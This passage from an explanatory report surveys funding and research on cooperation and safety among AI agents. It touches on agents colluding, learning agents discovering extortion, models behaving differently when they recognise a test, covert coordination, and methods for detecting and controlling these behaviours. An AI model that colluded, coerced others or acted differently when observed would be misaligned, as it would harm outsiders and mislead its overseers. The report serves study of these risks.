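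Researchers could begin to close this gap by checking whether results on one test predict results on another. Tešić and colleagues' skill estimates predicted most entries' results within Melting Pot better than the entries' average scores did, but whether the method would work on other suites is still unknown.

Researchers would need test scores from before release and records of behaviour afterwards to find out whether a test predicts how models behave in deployment. A marketplace could test several models with unfamiliar partners, assign them to customers at random, and then record broken agreements, how the gains were divided and any harm to outsiders. The test would be predictive if the models that scored best also behaved best in the market, and if this held for later models and new partners. To check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, researchers could replay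 real negotiations as tests and compare each model's choices with those it made when real money was involved.

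## Who funds the research

A company whose agent might do badly in a field trial of this kind has little reason to pay for one. Dedicated funding for research on cooperation between AI agents comes mainly from a few charities, a British public agency and Google. Google's DeepMind laboratory also did much of the early work on its own budget.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on "cooperative intelligence", the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines and organisations. A commentary in *Nature* in May 2021 announced the foundation and its $15 million in funding from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, which gave about $30 million in grants to various causes in 2025, according to its EA Forum wiki entry.

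The foundation's research agenda grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel and six colleagues. They divided the subject into four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and reputation systems. Dafoe and Graepel are now trustees of the foundation.

The foundation's *Announcements* describe its first major grant, $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Vincent Conitzer, who helped develop safe Pareto improvements, leads the lab, which works on game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The foundation's own donor gave the lab another $3 million. Other grants up to 2024 paid for several kinds of work that earlier sections covered:

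| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington and Berkeley** | $450,000 | cooperation and negotiation in language models |
| **Michigan** | $347,424 | measuring how cooperative agents are |
| **Oxford** | £166,370 | agents that take account of how others learn |
| **MIT** | $134,175 | the 2023 Melting Pot contest |
| **University College London** | £10,000 | opponent shaping in more complex games |

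The field is small enough that its leading researchers both receive grants and advise funders. Conitzer, Jakob Foerster (who introduced LOLA) and Natasha Jaques (who introduced the influence reward) have all received grants, and the Cooperative AI Foundation now lists all three as advisers.

The foundation also supports doctoral students. In February 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, as it reported in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One plans to look inside models for the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another to build "honeypot" agents that tempt others to collude. The highest-ranked applicants also receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The next round, described in *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but no tuition fees or living stipend. Applicants who study agents with identical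 goals are less likely to succeed, because the foundation believes the most important failures occur when agents' objectives differ.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London charity that began as a volunteer project in 2013. It makes some grants but mainly does its own research. It aims to reduce "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The charity set out its view of conflict in a 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The preface argues that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The charity is particularly worried about threats against altruistic values, such as threatening to cause suffering in order to coerce an agent that wants to prevent it.

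This is a claim about expected value, so it could hold even for unlikely threats if the harm would be large enough. Experiments give it only limited support. Learning agents have discovered extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so training for reward can produce coercive behaviour, but this result does not show how often coercion would lead to catastrophe.

The center's *Research* page lists two current agendas. The first concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that make conflict less harmful. The center has begun drafting policies that would encourage AI companies to build systems that use these agreements, and is studying when such efforts might backfire. The second concerns the personas that language models acquire in training. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the center describes an unpublished project on whether models become spiteful after training on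 constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the project.

Macroscopic Ventures also supports the center. Jesse Clifton, the center's executive director until January 2025, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. These ties probably help the organisations coordinate, but they also mean a mistaken priority could spread easily between them.

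### The 2026 joint call

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the funding call, and Schmidt Sciences manages it. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

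Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one or two years. Ten grants of the maximum size would use up the whole budget. Companies could join a project but not lead one.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic environments where researchers can study many agents over long periods and repeat one another's experiments.
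- The science of agent networks: how abilities and failures emerge in a population, including whether a group can act like a single agent with goals that none of its members has.
- Agent infrastructure: stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents responsible, and intervene.

The funders put particular weight on testbeds, because progress in the other areas is hard to measure without them.

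Most of the experiments covered so far would not qualify for this call. It excludes "toy systems", such as iterated games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to language-model agents with tools and lasting memory. It also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test the agents only alone or in pairs. These exclusions make sense for funders who want to know what happens in large deployments. But small games are still useful for isolating causes, so that work will need other funders.

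The call excludes two other kinds of work on problems that matter in practice. The first is solutions that rely on a single organisation controlling every agent, since the call focuses on agents with different principals. The second is work on unequal access to capable agents, which the funders regard as a separate agenda. This problem arose in Project Deal, where people with the weaker model got worse deals and hardly noticed.

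Three papers inspired the call, each from one of the organisations behind it:

- Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems, none of which has general intelligence by itself.
- ARIA's *Scaling Trust* thesis argues that agents need a secure way to make contracts at scale without intermediaries.
- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of agents can fail in ways that single agents can't.

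Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents may collude, cooperating when people don't want them to. The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, difficulty in making commitments, and feedback between agents that destabilises a whole network.

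Applications for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* closed on August 8, and the foundation promised decisions in autumn 2026. No list of winners seems to have appeared by early December.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA has a much larger programme of its own, *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate, coordinate and check one another's claims securely, both online and in the physical world. ARIA accepts proposals continuously and reviews them every quarter. Unlike the joint call, the programme lets companies apply directly.

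ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools, which are open-source by default. One at the Institute for Decentralized AI is automating the design of protocols for agents to interact. Another, at Edinburgh, is developing an agent that reasons about the security of such protocols. A Cambridge team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements to certify which policy a robot is following. Two more teams work on theory, including whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself, and "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. Such proofs could eventually support arrangements like the Airlock, which blocks an agent's action unless the agent proves that it respects a contract.

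The tools and agents will compete in an Arena, where they will face open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks. ARIA first planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027, so no results yet show whether the tools work together.

### Four priorities

The funders overlap, but they differ in what they most want to fix:

| Priority | Main supporters | What could still go wrong |
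|---|---|---|
| **Training agents to cooperate** | Cooperative AI Foundation | principals may prefer selfish agents |
| **Preventing catastrophic conflict** | Center on Long-Term Risk | agents may refuse the agreements meant to limit harm |
| **Infrastructure for agreements** | ARIA, joint call | agents may use it for threats or collusion |
| **Monitoring populations of agents** | joint call | harm may come faster than anyone can intervene |

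Progress on one priority can create problems for another. A system that makes promises credible may also make threats credible, which is the center's main concern. The joint call partly addresses this by including work on safer commitment methods and defences against malicious agents. Monitoring is useful even if the other three efforts disappoint, because it doesn't require agents to want to cooperate. But it does require access to what they say and do, which companies may not want to share.

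The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers some of the same topics, as well as norms, laws and rights. The joint call excludes purely conceptual or policy work.

### Will companies do it anyway?

The funders of the joint call expect markets to solve some of these problems and leave others unsolved. They ask applicants to identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes a commercial solution unlikely. For example, suppose a testbed costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $2 million, but any company that paid alone would lose $700,000. Each would rather let another pay, so the testbed is a public good, like the clean river in Cleanup.

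A sceptic can reply that companies already have a strong motive to make their agents cooperate, because customers won't use a purchasing agent that nobody trusts and a marketplace loses business if its contracts fail. Companies can also share costs, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did when they and several philanthropic partners put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Google DeepMind's researchers created Gathering, Melting Pot and Concordia without relying on charitable funding.

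This reply is convincing when the people who pay for a solution also benefit from it, but much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Two firms whose pricing agents collude have no reason to buy a collusion detector, because their customers bear the cost. Companies may also adopt an insecure protocol because their partners already use it, and replacing it later becomes expensive. Philanthropic money therefore seems most valuable for detecting harm to third parties and testing shared infrastructure early, and least valuable for making agents better at closing deals.

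### Skills that can also do harm

The second objection is that research on cooperation may teach agents to collude and manipulate. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that cooperative skills can be misused. An agent that understands others better can deceive them more easily, and one that can commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat.

The foundation aims for "differential progress", which means favouring abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of settings over those that are equally useful for harm. It asks fellowship applicants about the risks of their research and has funded a project at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' ability to coerce.

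The principle is hard to apply to some of the foundation's own subjects. Opponent shaping can lead to either cooperation or exploitation, so whether funding it is differential progress depends on who the agents will interact with. A reviewer could at least ask applicants to test a method against weaker learners and measure its effects on outsiders, instead of reporting only how well copies of the agent cooperate. Publication is also a problem, because a grant's conditions don't bind the people who later read the paper.

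### When the funder builds the agents

Google DeepMind helps fund the joint call and also develops the kind of agents that the researchers will study. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* that agent-based tools were central to Google's developer conference, held the month before the announcement. The call also cites A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025, as an example of the infrastructure that now needs attention. According to the call, such protocols tend to be designed for usefulness first and security second.

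That criticism suggests that Google's involvement hasn't kept its own technology out of scope. The company can also offer expertise that outsiders lack. But a funder can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, as well as by influencing the answers. Each organisation in the joint call may attach its own conditions to the projects it pays for, so the terms of individual grants will matter.

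Other funders have ties to developers too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees include two Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties are not evidence that a funder has distorted a result, but they are a reason for organisations with no stake in deployed agents to fund some of the research on them, and for grant terms to be published with the findings.
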